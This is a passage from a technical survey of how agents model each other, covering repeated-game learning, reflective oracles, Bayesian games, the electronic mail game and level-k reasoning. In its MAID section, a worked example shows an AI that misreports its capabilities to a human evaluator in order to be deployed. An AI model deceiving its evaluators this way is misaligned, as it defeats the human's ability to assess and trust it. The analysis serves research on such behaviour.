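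Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that to reach equilibrium, agents need to be able to learn optimal play, but not every strategy that someone might play. Norman shows that their beliefs can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, where agents gain by making matching choices.

Matching pennies is harder. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves a result for games like it that holds for any priors and learning rules. The starting point is a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Before play begins, a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, is added to each payoff. Each player knows its own payoffs and the distribution, but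 not the other's payoffs. The players repeat the game forever, maximise their payoffs perfectly with any discount factor below 1, and learn only from the actions they observe.

Let $q_t$ be the probabilities with which a player actually chooses its actions in round $t$, and let $p_t$ be the other player's forecast of them. Foster and Young count a player as learning to predict if its mean squared error goes to zero:

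$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_t - q_t|^2 = 0.$$

A player can make occasional bad forecasts and still count as having learned to predict. Even so, if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

The reason is easiest to see for agents that care only about the next round. Suppose B normally wins or loses 1, but gets 1.013 for showing tails when A shows heads. B is willing to randomize only if it expects the same payoff from heads and tails, which happens only when it forecasts A's chance of heads as exactly 2/4.013, or about 0.4984. After any finite number of rounds, B's forecast can have only finitely many values. Since the payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the chance that one of these values is exactly right is zero.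 The same is true of A, so both agents choose heads or tails without randomizing in every round. But two agents that predict well and best-respond can't both play this way, so at least one of them must be predicting badly. Patient agents could also use long conditional strategies, and much of the proof is devoted to ruling those out.

The theorem depends heavily on perfect maximisation. An agent that tolerates a loss of a thousandth of a unit can randomise under a range of forecasts, so the argument no longer applies to it. For real programs, the theorem is therefore best read as a warning that very good prediction conflicts with exact best response in such games.

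### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 as a way for programs to reason about each other without running each other forever. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query during its calculations. In this case, the query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$, and a number $p$, and it amounts to the question of whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random. (For a program that might never finish, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or the other.)

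$T$ may itself query the oracle, which seems to allow a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong.

The contradiction disappears if the oracle can answer randomly. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r = 1/2$, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer yes with any probability, including $1/2$. Any other value of $r$ would require the oracle to give a definite answer, which the program would then make false.

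The same trick lets an agent choose a best action. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent's two actions have expected values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big)$$

and queries the oracle about whether this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.4 the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If $\beta$ is better, the oracle answers no and the agent takes $\beta$. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomize, and the agent randomizes with it. In matching pennies between two such agents, the only consistent answers have both of them showing heads half the time.

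### A class that contains its own best responders

Leike and colleagues used this device to solve the grain of truth problem. They consider the class of all programs that can query one particular reflective oracle, which includes every ordinary computable strategy. Programs are finite strings, so an agent can list them and give each a positive prior probability. With the oracle's help, one program in the class can calculate the prediction from averaging over the whole list, and another can play a best response to that prediction. An agent that best-responds to its beliefs about the class is therefore in the class, and the other agents have already given it a positive probability.

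Wyeth and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict the impossibility results. The class lacks the third of the four properties listed above. One strategy in the class queries the oracle in round $t$ about program number $t$ on the list, then does the opposite of what that program would do. Each deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so there is at least one round in which this contrary strategy never takes the same action. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because their payoffs can be any real numbers in a range, which a countable class of programs can't represent. The oracle also has some freedom in how it completes programs that never finish, and this can make two actions exactly equal in value.

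The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then follows for Bayesian agents in repeated games, but didn't fully prove it. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, give a full proof. They also show that the agents don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, and extend the construction to games with more than two actions.

If the agents don't know what game they are playing, a grain of truth isn't enough to ensure that they learn to respond well to each other. In an example from the 2016 paper, one agent in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third, although either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Each keeps to its own pattern because its prior makes any change look likely to end all its future rewards, so it never finds out that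 this belief is false.

Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the agents explore. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the probabilities it currently assigns, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then picks again. Agents that do this reach approximate equilibrium even if they don't know at first that other agents exist.

| Agents | Conditions | What they reach |
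|---|---|---|
| Bayesian (Kalai and Lehrer) | Repeated game, own payoffs known, grain of truth | Play close to an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Bayesian with a shared oracle (Wyeth and colleagues) | Known, computable repeated game | The same, with the grain of truth built in |
| Optimal agents that know each other's strategies (Leike and colleagues) | Known game, shared oracle | An exact Nash equilibrium |
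| Thompson samplers with a shared oracle (Leike and colleagues; Wyeth and colleagues) | Any computable game, even an unknown one | Each within ε of a best response, with a probability that approaches 1 |

Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent predicting others who are predicting it should also model itself. Their agents' hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent, so each agent predicts its own actions too. They prove the existence of a predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Agents built on it have a grain of truth, so their predictions of themselves and each other can be consistent at every level of the regress. They don't necessarily reach a Nash equilibrium, because each treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. This leads to what the paper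 calls embedded equilibria.

### What a real program could do

No program can compute a reflective oracle to a known precision. If one could, a second program could use it to compute the oracle's answer about the second program's own behaviour and then do the opposite. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, however, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, but there is no general way to tell how close any guess is.

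Leike and colleagues describe such a program. It puts all possible queries in order. At stage $k$ it guesses the answers to the first $k$ queries, runs the programs in them for $k$ steps, and checks whether the results contradict its guesses. If every way of continuing leads to a contradiction, it changes an earlier guess. It changes each guess only finitely many times, so its answers eventually settle, but an agent that has to act by a deadline can't know whether they have settled by then.

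The need for a shared oracle is probably a bigger problem. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers when a game has several equilibria. In the message-format game from earlier, one oracle might lead both agents to use the first format, while another might lead both to use the second. Two agents with different oracles could each make consistent predictions and still choose different formats. A shared oracle settles which equilibrium both agents expect, much as an obvious meeting place does for the couple lost in the department store. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify this assumption in the real world, though they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

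Learning could also take too long. A typical prior over programs gives an $n$-bit program a probability of about $2^{-n}$. By the earlier calculation, an agent might make up to about 35,000 bad forecasts before it learned to predict a 1,000-bit program, and up to about 35 million for a million-bit program, which is still tiny for modern software. These are upper limits, and learning may be much faster in practice, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

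### Predicting a more capable agent

The oracle results concern agents that are equally powerful in that they can all query the same oracle. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, but an agent that faces a much more capable agent is less powerful than its environment.

Suppose A is an ordinary chess player and B is a strong chess engine. If A could predict B's move in every position, A could play those moves and would be as good as B. Since A isn't, there must be positions where it can't predict B's move, including those where B's extra skill matters. But A can still predict that B will win, because this requires knowing only what B is trying to do and how well it has done before. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points above its opponent should score about 99 per cent of the available points. A's prediction is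 enough for it to turn down a bet on the game, but not to prepare a defence against B's next attack.

A can still predict B's move when even a weak player would see the right one, such as recapturing a queen, or when one action is best whatever the other player does, as in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Given enough time, A could also predict every move by running B's program, but then it could use the program to play just as well. If A is wrong about what B wants, it may fail to predict even the result. For example, A might expect a strong chess engine to win when the engine is trying to lose and is very good at it.

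B may still be able to predict A quite well, which would make the modelling one-sided. Calling the result an equilibrium between two agents that understand each other would overstate how well A understands B.

### When to assume complete mutual modelling

A practical test is to work out how wrong A's prediction of B could be before A's best action changes, and compare this margin with A's past errors in similar situations. If the margin is clearly larger, A can act as if the two agents modelled each other completely.

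In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, no error in predicting the other agent changes the best action, so it is harmless to assume that agents A and B model each other completely. In a stag hunt, the assumption can matter. Suppose cooperating is best for A if B is at least 75 per cent likely to cooperate. A can safely assume that both will hunt the stag if it predicts 95 per cent and its forecasts have usually been within 5 points, but not if it predicts 80 per cent and is often wrong by 10 points. If A has no record of dealing with B, it should assume complete modelling only when its best action would be the same anyway.

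A should also be careful about which rounds it counts as similar. B's behaviour when it had little to gain from cheating is weak evidence of what it will do when it has a lot to gain. A more capable B may also have built up a good record on purpose, and an update to B's program may make its old record useless as evidence.

Matching pennies never passes the test if A is trying to outguess B. In equilibrium B shows heads half the time, the point at which A's best action changes, so the margin is zero. A should toss its coin instead of trying to predict B's choice. It will then break even on average against any opponent that can't foresee the toss, however well it models everything else about A.

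## Assigning probabilities to what the other agent wants and believes

If agent A assigns probabilities to what agent B might want, it runs into the regress again, because B's choice also depends on what B thinks A wants. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for game theory's slow progress on games whose players are unsure of the rules. The number of expectations at each level also grows with the number of players. In a ten-player game, each player needs 9 expectations about the others' payoffs and 81 about the others' expectations.

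Harsanyi's solution was to include in each player's type both its payoffs and all its beliefs about the other players. He then imagined a lottery before the game that draws a type for each player. Each player sees only its own type, but they all know the odds. This makes the game like a card game in which the players know the rules and the deck but not each other's hands, and game theory could already analyse games of that kind.

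### From a list of types to an equilibrium

As a procedure, the method has four steps:

1. List the types that each agent could be.
2. Give every combination of types a probability.
3. Choose a strategy for every type, including types that neither agent turns out to be.
4. Check that each type's strategy is a best response, given what that type believes.

Take the stag hunt from earlier, in which cooperating pays 4 if the other agent cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, while defecting always pays 3. Suppose that hunting the stag requires a tool, and an agent without the tool gets 0 from cooperating whatever the other agent does. (Harsanyi handles actions that a player can't take in a similar way, by giving them payoffs so low that the player would never choose them.) Both agents know these odds:

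| | B has the tool | B lacks the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A has the tool | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A lacks the tool | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Whether an agent has the tool is evidence about whether the other has it, perhaps because the same firm supplies both. For the third step, we can try the strategy "cooperate if you have the tool, otherwise defect". If A has the tool, the probability that B has it too is $0.6/0.7 = 6/7$. Cooperating is then worth $4 \times 6/7 \approx 3.43$ to A, which is more than the 3 it would get by defecting. If A lacks the tool, defecting gets it 3 instead of 0. The same goes for B, so these strategies pass the fourth step.

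They form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In general, let $s_i(t_i)$ be the action that agent $i$ chooses if its type is $t_i$, and let $p_i(t_j \mid t_i)$ be the probability this type gives to the other agent being type $t_j$. The strategies are in equilibrium if, for both agents, every type and every alternative action $a$,

$$\sum_{t_j} p_i(t_j \mid t_i)\, u_i\big(s_i(t_i), s_j(t_j); t_i, t_j\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{t_j} p_i(t_j \mid t_i)\, u_i\big(a, s_j(t_j); t_i, t_j\big).$$

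The left side is the average payoff from following the strategy, and the right side is the average payoff from taking action $a$ instead. A game can have several such equilibria. In this one, every type defecting is also an equilibrium.

Types that neither agent is can still affect the result, so they need strategies too. Suppose each agent has a 70 per cent chance of having the tool, independently of the other. Cooperating is then worth at most $4 \times 0.7 = 2.8$, so even an agent with the tool defects. If both agents have the tool, they get 3 each instead of 4, only because each thinks the other might lack it.

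Harsanyi suggests assigning the probabilities by treating the players as drawn at random from populations that contain a mix of types. This is practical for a program that deals with many others. If A has met 1,000 agents in the same marketplace and 700 of them had the tool, 0.7 is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the next one has it. *Agents That Model Agents* (2026) applies types to software from different vendors that would jointly control a 6G mobile network. In that setting, an agent's type also includes how it observes the network. The agents exchange messages every round but don't see each other's types directly.

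### Belief hierarchies

In the first version of the example, if A has the tool, it assigns a probability of 6/7 to B having it too. A also assigns a probability of 6/7 to B being equally confident that A has the tool, and 1/7 to B thinking there is only a 1/3 chance that A has it. The four numbers in the table also determine A's beliefs about B's beliefs about A's beliefs, and every level after that.

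This endless sequence is A's belief hierarchy. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* builds it up with

$$X_0 = \Theta, \qquad X_n = X_{n-1} \times \Delta(X_{n-1}).$$

Here $\Theta$ contains the possible facts (in the example, who has the tool), and $\Delta(X)$ is the set of all probability distributions over $X$. A's first-level belief is a distribution over the facts. Its second-level belief is a distribution over the facts together with B's first-level beliefs, and so on.

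Harsanyi's method left open whether some hierarchies are too complicated for any list of types. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir settled this in 1985. They took all the hierarchies whose levels agree with one another, so that A's second-level belief, for example, implies the same odds about the tool as its first-level belief. The agents must also take it for granted that each other's beliefs agree in this way. Mertens and Zamir showed that each such hierarchy amounts to a single probability distribution over the facts and the other agent's hierarchy. A hierarchy can therefore serve as a type, and the set of all of them is known as the universal type space. (*Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* extends types to agents that reason to a finite depth, and finds that no single space contains all of the resulting type spaces.)

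So using types loses no generality in principle, but the universal space is far too big for a program, which has to use a short list of types instead. A short list involves strong, unchecked assumptions about the agents' beliefs. For example, the table above implies that a B without the tool assigns a probability of exactly 1/3 to A having it, and that A is certain of this.

### Agents without a common prior

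The example also assumed a common prior, because both agents' beliefs came from the same table. Types don't require a common prior, since a modeller could specify each type's beliefs separately. Assuming one means assuming that the agents disagree only because they have seen different things.

When each agent has two possible types and all the probabilities are above zero, a common prior exists exactly when having the tool multiplies each agent's odds that the other has it by the same factor. An A with the tool gives odds of 6 to 1 that B has it, and an A without it gives odds of 1 to 2, so A's factor is 12. In the table, B's factor is also 12. If B instead thinks that the agents got their tools independently, B's factor is 1, and no common prior can produce both agents' beliefs.

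Two separately trained AI systems could easily fail this test. Each system's expectations come from its own training data and feedback, and there was no earlier stage at which both agreed on the odds. Their disagreement could be attributed entirely to different information only if both had started from the same beliefs and updated them by Bayes' rule. A neural network usually starts from random numbers that don't express beliefs about anyone, and standard training doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

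Systems trained on much the same text may still have similar expectations, which is often enough for an equilibrium to hold. If an equipped B gave odds of 5 to 1 instead of 6 to 1, cooperating would still be worth about 3.33 to it, so the equilibrium would remain.

The equilibrium formula also works without a common prior, because each agent can have its own $p_i$, but A can then no longer work out B's beliefs from its own. Suppose A has the beliefs in the table, but B thinks that A has a 70 per cent chance of having the tool, whether or not B has it. B then defects even if it has the tool, because cooperating is worth at most 2.8. If A knows what B believes, it defects too and gets 3, but if it assumes that B's beliefs also come from the table, it may cooperate and get 0.

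*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) covers models in which each player has its own version of the game. In the simplest of these models, a set of actions counts as an equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every player's version. In the example, only mutual defection qualifies, because no equilibrium in B's version includes cooperation. But if A doesn't know that B sees the game differently, A could well cooperate, so this kind of equilibrium can be a poor prediction of what mistaken agents will do.

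### The electronic mail game

Even when agents share a common prior, tiny doubts at a high level of a belief hierarchy can decide what they do. Rubinstein (1989) showed this in *The Electronic Mail Game*, where two players communicate over an unreliable channel. The following version uses the payoffs from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

A and B normally exchange data in an old format, but with probability 0.49 there is a fault and both should switch to a new format. If both switch when there is a fault, each gets 2. An agent that switches alone gets −4. An agent that stays with the old format gets 0 if there is a fault, and 2 if there is no fault and the other agent stays too. Only A can see whether there is a fault.

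If there is one, A's mail system automatically notifies B. B's system automatically confirms, A's system confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability $e$. Each agent sees only how many messages its own system has sent, and that number is its type.

If there is no fault, A stays, since switching can't do better. Now suppose B's system has sent nothing. Either there is no fault, or there is one and A's first message got lost. With $e = 0.01$, B is 99 per cent sure that there is no fault, so it stays.

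Next, suppose there is a fault, and A has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either A's message got lost, which had a probability of $e$, or B's confirmation did, which had a probability of $(1-e)e$. The probability that it was A's message is therefore

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)e} = \frac{1}{2-e},$$

or about 0.503. In that case B has sent nothing and will stay. Even if B is sure to switch in the other case, switching is worth only about $-4 \times 0.503 + 2 \times 0.497 \approx -1$ to A, so A stays and gets 0.

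Suppose B has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. B's confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than A's reply. If the confirmation was lost, A has sent only one message and will stay, so B stays too. The same reasoning then applies to A after two messages, to B after two, and so on without end. If a thousand messages get through, both agents know about the fault, know that the other knows, and so on for hundreds of levels, but neither switches. They average 1.02 each, although they could average 2 if the fault were common knowledge.

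The automatic confirmations cause the trouble. Suppose instead that A's system sends one message and B's system never replies. When there is a fault, A is 99 per cent sure that B knows about it, so switching is worth $2 \times 0.99 - 4 \times 0.01 = 1.94$ to A if B switches whenever it gets the message. Both agents switching in these cases is now an equilibrium, and A averages about 1.97. With confirmations, an agent that gets no reply becomes less sure that its last message arrived, and one of the agents always ends up in that position.

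The result also depends on the payoffs. With these numbers, an agent should switch only if the probability that the other will switch is above 2/3, and for an agent waiting for a reply that probability can't be above 1/2. If the loss from switching alone were 1 instead of 4, the threshold would be 1/3, and it would be an equilibrium for A to switch whenever it saw a fault and for B to switch after one message. Where the result does hold, it is fairly robust. *Faulty Communication* finds that it still holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players.

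The game shows how cutting a hierarchy short can change a model's prediction. If a modeller stops at level 20 and treats the fault as common knowledge from there on, the model has an equilibrium in which both agents switch. If the modeller instead assumes that an agent at the last level thinks there is probably no fault, both agents stay, even though the two models agree about the first 20 levels. Real agents may avoid the problem by stopping their reasoning after a few steps.

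### Influence diagrams for agents with different beliefs

Lists of types can hide the structure of a game, such as who sees what before acting. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) shows this structure as a graph. Its nodes are chance events, decisions and payoffs, and an arrow into a decision marks something the agent sees before deciding. In an ordinary MAID, all the agents know that the diagram is correct. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, extended the method to agents that believe different diagrams are correct. Their model contains a set of diagrams, each with every agent's probabilities over the whole set. These probabilities can refer back to the diagram they are attached to, so a finite set can represent an endless hierarchy of beliefs.

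In their main example, a human evaluates an AI that has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. The AI reports its capabilities, and the human decides whether to deploy it. The human can see the capabilities directly and is testing for honesty, so deploying an honest AI is worth 1 to the human and deploying a dishonest one is worth −5. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. But the AI thinks that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and can see only the report, and it thinks this is common knowledge. An AI with high capabilities therefore reports low ones. The human sees that the report is false and doesn't deploy the AI, but would have deployed it if it had reported honestly.

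These beliefs can't come from a common prior. The AI gives the human's version of the game a probability of zero under both diagrams, so any prior that fits the AI's beliefs must also give it zero. But the human is certain of that version, which is the true one. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that beliefs with a common prior have measure zero among all possible beliefs. Roughly, this means that beliefs chosen at random would almost never have a common prior.

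They prove that a Nash equilibrium exists if there are finitely many diagrams, every variable has finitely many values, and each agent remembers everything it has seen and done. The last condition could fail for an AI model that loses its context between sessions. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who is playing matching pennies. He has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten it, and he loses if the two moves differ. If he must randomize separately each time, the moves can differ, and the game has no equilibrium. An equilibrium exists if he can randomize once at the start and use the result for both moves.

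The existence proof doesn't provide a fast way to find an equilibrium, and Foxabbott and colleagues give no bound on the computation required. Results for ordinary diagrams suggest that it can be large. Even when every agent's strategy is known, computing the probability of an event is in general PP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Fox and colleagues note that the time needed grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree, so sparse diagrams can still be manageable. The extended model includes ordinary diagrams as a special case, so its worst case is at least as hard.

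Large hierarchies add to the computation. If each agent considers three models of the other at each of five levels, there are $3^5 = 243$ decision problems at the bottom, unless some of them coincide. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, give an efficient algorithm that compresses one kind of belief structure, a graph of beliefs about who is rational, to its smallest equivalent form.

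Nash equilibrium is also too weak for this setting. In the evaluation example, the human is certain that the AI's version of the game is false, and so expects never to play it. An equilibrium therefore allows the human's strategy to specify random behaviour in that version. But the AI thinks that this version is the real one, and has no reason to expect a rational human to act at random there.

Foxabbott and colleagues therefore propose a second solution for hierarchies of finite depth. It starts at the lowest level, where one agent's behaviour is fixed, and finds the other agent's best response. It then treats this response as fixed one level up, and repeats the process until it reaches the real game. In the example, suppose the AI thinks the human expects honest reports. The AI then predicts the human will deploy it if it reports low capabilities, so it always reports low capabilities.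 The human foresees this and deploys the AI only if its report is true.

### Signs that the model is failing

Leaving B's true type off the list can make A certain of something false, as in the earlier example of a B that cooperates 60 per cent of the time, but it can also leave A's odds unchanged. Suppose that, in repeated hunts, A expects a B with the tool to cooperate in 98 per cent of rounds and a B without it to cooperate in 2 per cent. B then cooperates and defects in turn for six rounds, perhaps because it shares the tool with a third agent. This record is equally probable under both types, about 1 in 133,000, so A's odds don't change. A would notice the problem only by checking how probable the record was under each type, as well as which type fits it better. A very low probability under every type doesn't prove that the true type is missing, because any long record of random behaviour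 is improbable, but here a B with the tool would usually have cooperated all six times.

The recommended action can also depend on beliefs nobody can measure, even when the model includes the true type. A can estimate how many agents have a tool by counting them, but it has no similar way to find out what B thinks A thinks B will do. One practical check is to change the assumption at the bottom of the hierarchy and see whether the recommended action changes.

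In the evaluation example, suppose the AI thinks that the human expects random reports instead of honest ones. The human would then learn nothing from the report, and deploying the AI would be worth $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$ to the human whatever the AI reported. The AI would expect to be deployed in any case, so it would have no reason to prefer lying to telling the truth. The prediction that a highly capable AI will lie therefore depends on a guess about what the AI thinks the human expects. Under either assumption, the human's best policy is to deploy the AI only if its report is true, because the human can see the AI's capabilities.

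## Limiting how deeply agents reason about each other

In the electronic mail game, agents that reason without limit keep using the old format even after a thousand messages get through, while agents that stop earlier can do better. People mostly stop after one to three steps, and every program must stop eventually because its computing time is limited. A model with a finite depth of reasoning is therefore often more realistic than an equilibrium, and it ends the regress. But the modeller has to choose where the reasoning starts and how far it goes.

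### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

In a level-k model, a level-0 agent doesn't think about the other agent at all. It follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 agent plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 agent plays a best response to level 1, and so on. If $a^{(k)}$ is the action of a level-$k$ agent and BR stands for the best response, then

$$a^{(k)} = \mathrm{BR}\big(a^{(k-1)}\big).$$

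If 1 per cent of messages are lost in the electronic mail game and a level-0 agent switches formats as soon as it knows about the fault, two level-2 agents will both switch once each has sent two messages. This happens in 97 per cent of faults. For every two further levels, each agent must send one more message. Agents that reason to a moderate depth will therefore nearly always coordinate, and only agents that reason without limit are sure to fail.

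A level-k agent assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below it. In 2004, Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model, in which an agent instead expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels. If $f(h)$ is the share of level-$h$ agents in the population, a level-$k$ agent gives each lower level $h$ a probability of

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{j<k} f(j)}, \qquad f(h) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^h}{h!}.$$

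The second formula is the Poisson distribution, and $\tau$ is the average level. Camerer and colleagues found that values between 1 and 2 account for the results of nearly 100 games, and suggested 1.5 for games nobody has studied. With that value, 22 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2, 13 per cent at level 3, and the rest at higher levels. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses this default as a benchmark for 1,500 games without earlier human data.

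### The 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game in which the levels are easy to tell apart. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each gets what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets another 20 shekels. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20. Level 1 therefore asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students who hadn't studied game theory:

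| Request | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 11–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–9 |
| Equilibrium | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Students | 6% | 12% | 30% | 32% | 6% | 1% | 13% |

Nearly three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, and almost all of them explained their choice by level-k reasoning. The lower requests were mostly guesses, and only one student described a fourth step.

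In the original game, each further step costs a player one guaranteed shekel. When 53 students played a version in which every request below 20 guaranteed the same 17 shekels, they still rarely went past three steps, so the lost shekel doesn't seem to explain why people stop. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that people stop because they don't expect others to take more than two steps. If so, how far an agent reasons in one game may depend on who it thinks it is playing, and it may reason further against someone else.

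The cognitive hierarchy model gives different answers for the same game. With $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 player thinks it faces level 0 with probability 0.4 and level 1 with probability 0.6. Asking for 19 is then worth $19 + 20 \times 0.4 = 27$, and asking for 18 is worth $18 + 20 \times 0.6 = 30$. A level-3 player assigns probability 0.41 to level 1 and 0.31 to level 2, so it also asks for 18, which is worth about 26.3, while 17 is worth only 23.2. The model therefore predicts that about 2 per cent of players ask for 17, but 32 per cent of the students did. Arad and Rubinstein's data fit best with $\tau = 2.36$, so the default of 1.5 can be quite inaccurate for a particular game.

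### How much depends on level 0

Suppose level 0 in the 11–20 game chooses at random instead of asking for 20. Each number then has a 10 per cent chance, so asking for 19 yields 21 on average, asking for 18 yields 20, and level 1 still asks for 19. In few games does level 1's choice stay the same when the assumption about level 0 changes this much.

Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, put the amounts in a row of boxes and paid the bonus for choosing the box just to the left of the other player's. In one version the boxes ran 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, with 20 at the far right. The predictions now depend heavily on level 0:

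| Level | If level 0 takes 20 | If level 0 chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 19 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 13 | 11 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 |

Many players in Zurich took 19 or another large amount. Choosing 19 requires nine steps of reasoning if level 0 takes 20, but only one if level 0 chooses at random. The players probably weren't reasoning nine steps deep. Taking 19 gives up only 1 compared with taking 20, and has some chance of winning the bonus if the other players' choices are spread out.

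Goeree and colleagues built this into a model in which each level plays a noisy best response and expects noise from the level below. A player chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\pi(a)/\mu}$, where $\pi(a)$ is the action's expected payoff and a larger $\mu$ means more noise. They fitted several models to the ordinary 11–20 game and used them to predict choices in five variants. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and reproducing the observed frequencies scores 100, the noisy model scored 81, and the best of four level-k models scored 60. A noisy equilibrium model without levels scored 79. In these games, modelling players as expecting noise seems to matter more for predicting choices than modelling them as differing in depth.

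The players also had to guess what the others would do. All four level-k models predicted these guesses worse than a model in which every box was equally likely. Most players spread their guesses over three to seven boxes, whereas a level-k player would be certain of one action whenever players one level below always take that action.

Better descriptions of level 0 also help. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) builds level 0 from features of the payoff table, such as which action has the highest possible payoff and which has the best worst case, and this greatly improved the predictions of level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. However, those features describe how people play and may not suit a trading bot.

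In some games, the behaviour assumed for level 0 determines what every higher level does. In the stag hunt from earlier, cooperating is the best response only if the other agent is at least 75 per cent likely to cooperate. If level 0 chooses at random, level 1 defects, and so does every level above it. If level 0 cooperates, they all cooperate. Deeper reasoning therefore can't correct a wrong assumption about level 0.

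### Planning with a model of the other agent

Level-k models mostly describe a single choice. In longer interactions, A needs to keep updating its model of B. The standard tool for one agent acting under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run payoff.

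Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended this to the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), in which A assigns probabilities to pairs $(s, m)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $m$ is a model of B. The model can be as simple as a fixed probability for each action, or it can include B's own beliefs, payoffs and abilities, with B assumed to act rationally on them.

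After A acts and receives an observation $o_A$, the update has four steps:

1. For each model $m$, solve B's decision problem to predict B's action $a_B$.
2. Work out how both actions together, written $a$, would change the physical state.
3. For each observation $o_B$ that B might have received, update the beliefs inside B's model.
4. Weight each resulting pair by how well it predicts $o_A$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

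In one formula, the new probability of the pair $(s', m')$ is

$$b'(s',m') \propto \sum_{s,m} b(s,m) \sum_{a_B} P(a_B \mid m)\, T(s' \mid s,a)\, O_A(o_A \mid s',a) \sum_{o_B} O_B(o_B \mid s',a)\, \mathbf{1}[m \to m'].$$

$T$ gives the probability of the new state, and $O_A$ and $O_B$ give the probabilities of what each agent observes. The last term is 1 if B's action and observation would turn model $m$ into $m'$, and 0 otherwise.

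One example is a game with two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The payoff is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. If it thinks the tiger is on the left with probability $p$, opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of $10p - 100(1-p)$. With one round left, this is better than listening only if $p$ is above 0.9. One growl from the left raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97.

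Now B plays too. When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, so A's earlier growls become worthless. Each agent can also hear a door creak when the other opens it, though not perfectly. Suppose A knows that B starts with no idea where the tiger is. A predicts that B will listen. A listens as well, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. A's updated probabilities are:

| | B thinks left is 85% likely | B thinks left is 15% likely |
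|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 72% | 13% |
| Tiger on the right | 2% | 13% |

A is now 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left and about 75 per cent sure that B also thinks the left is more likely.

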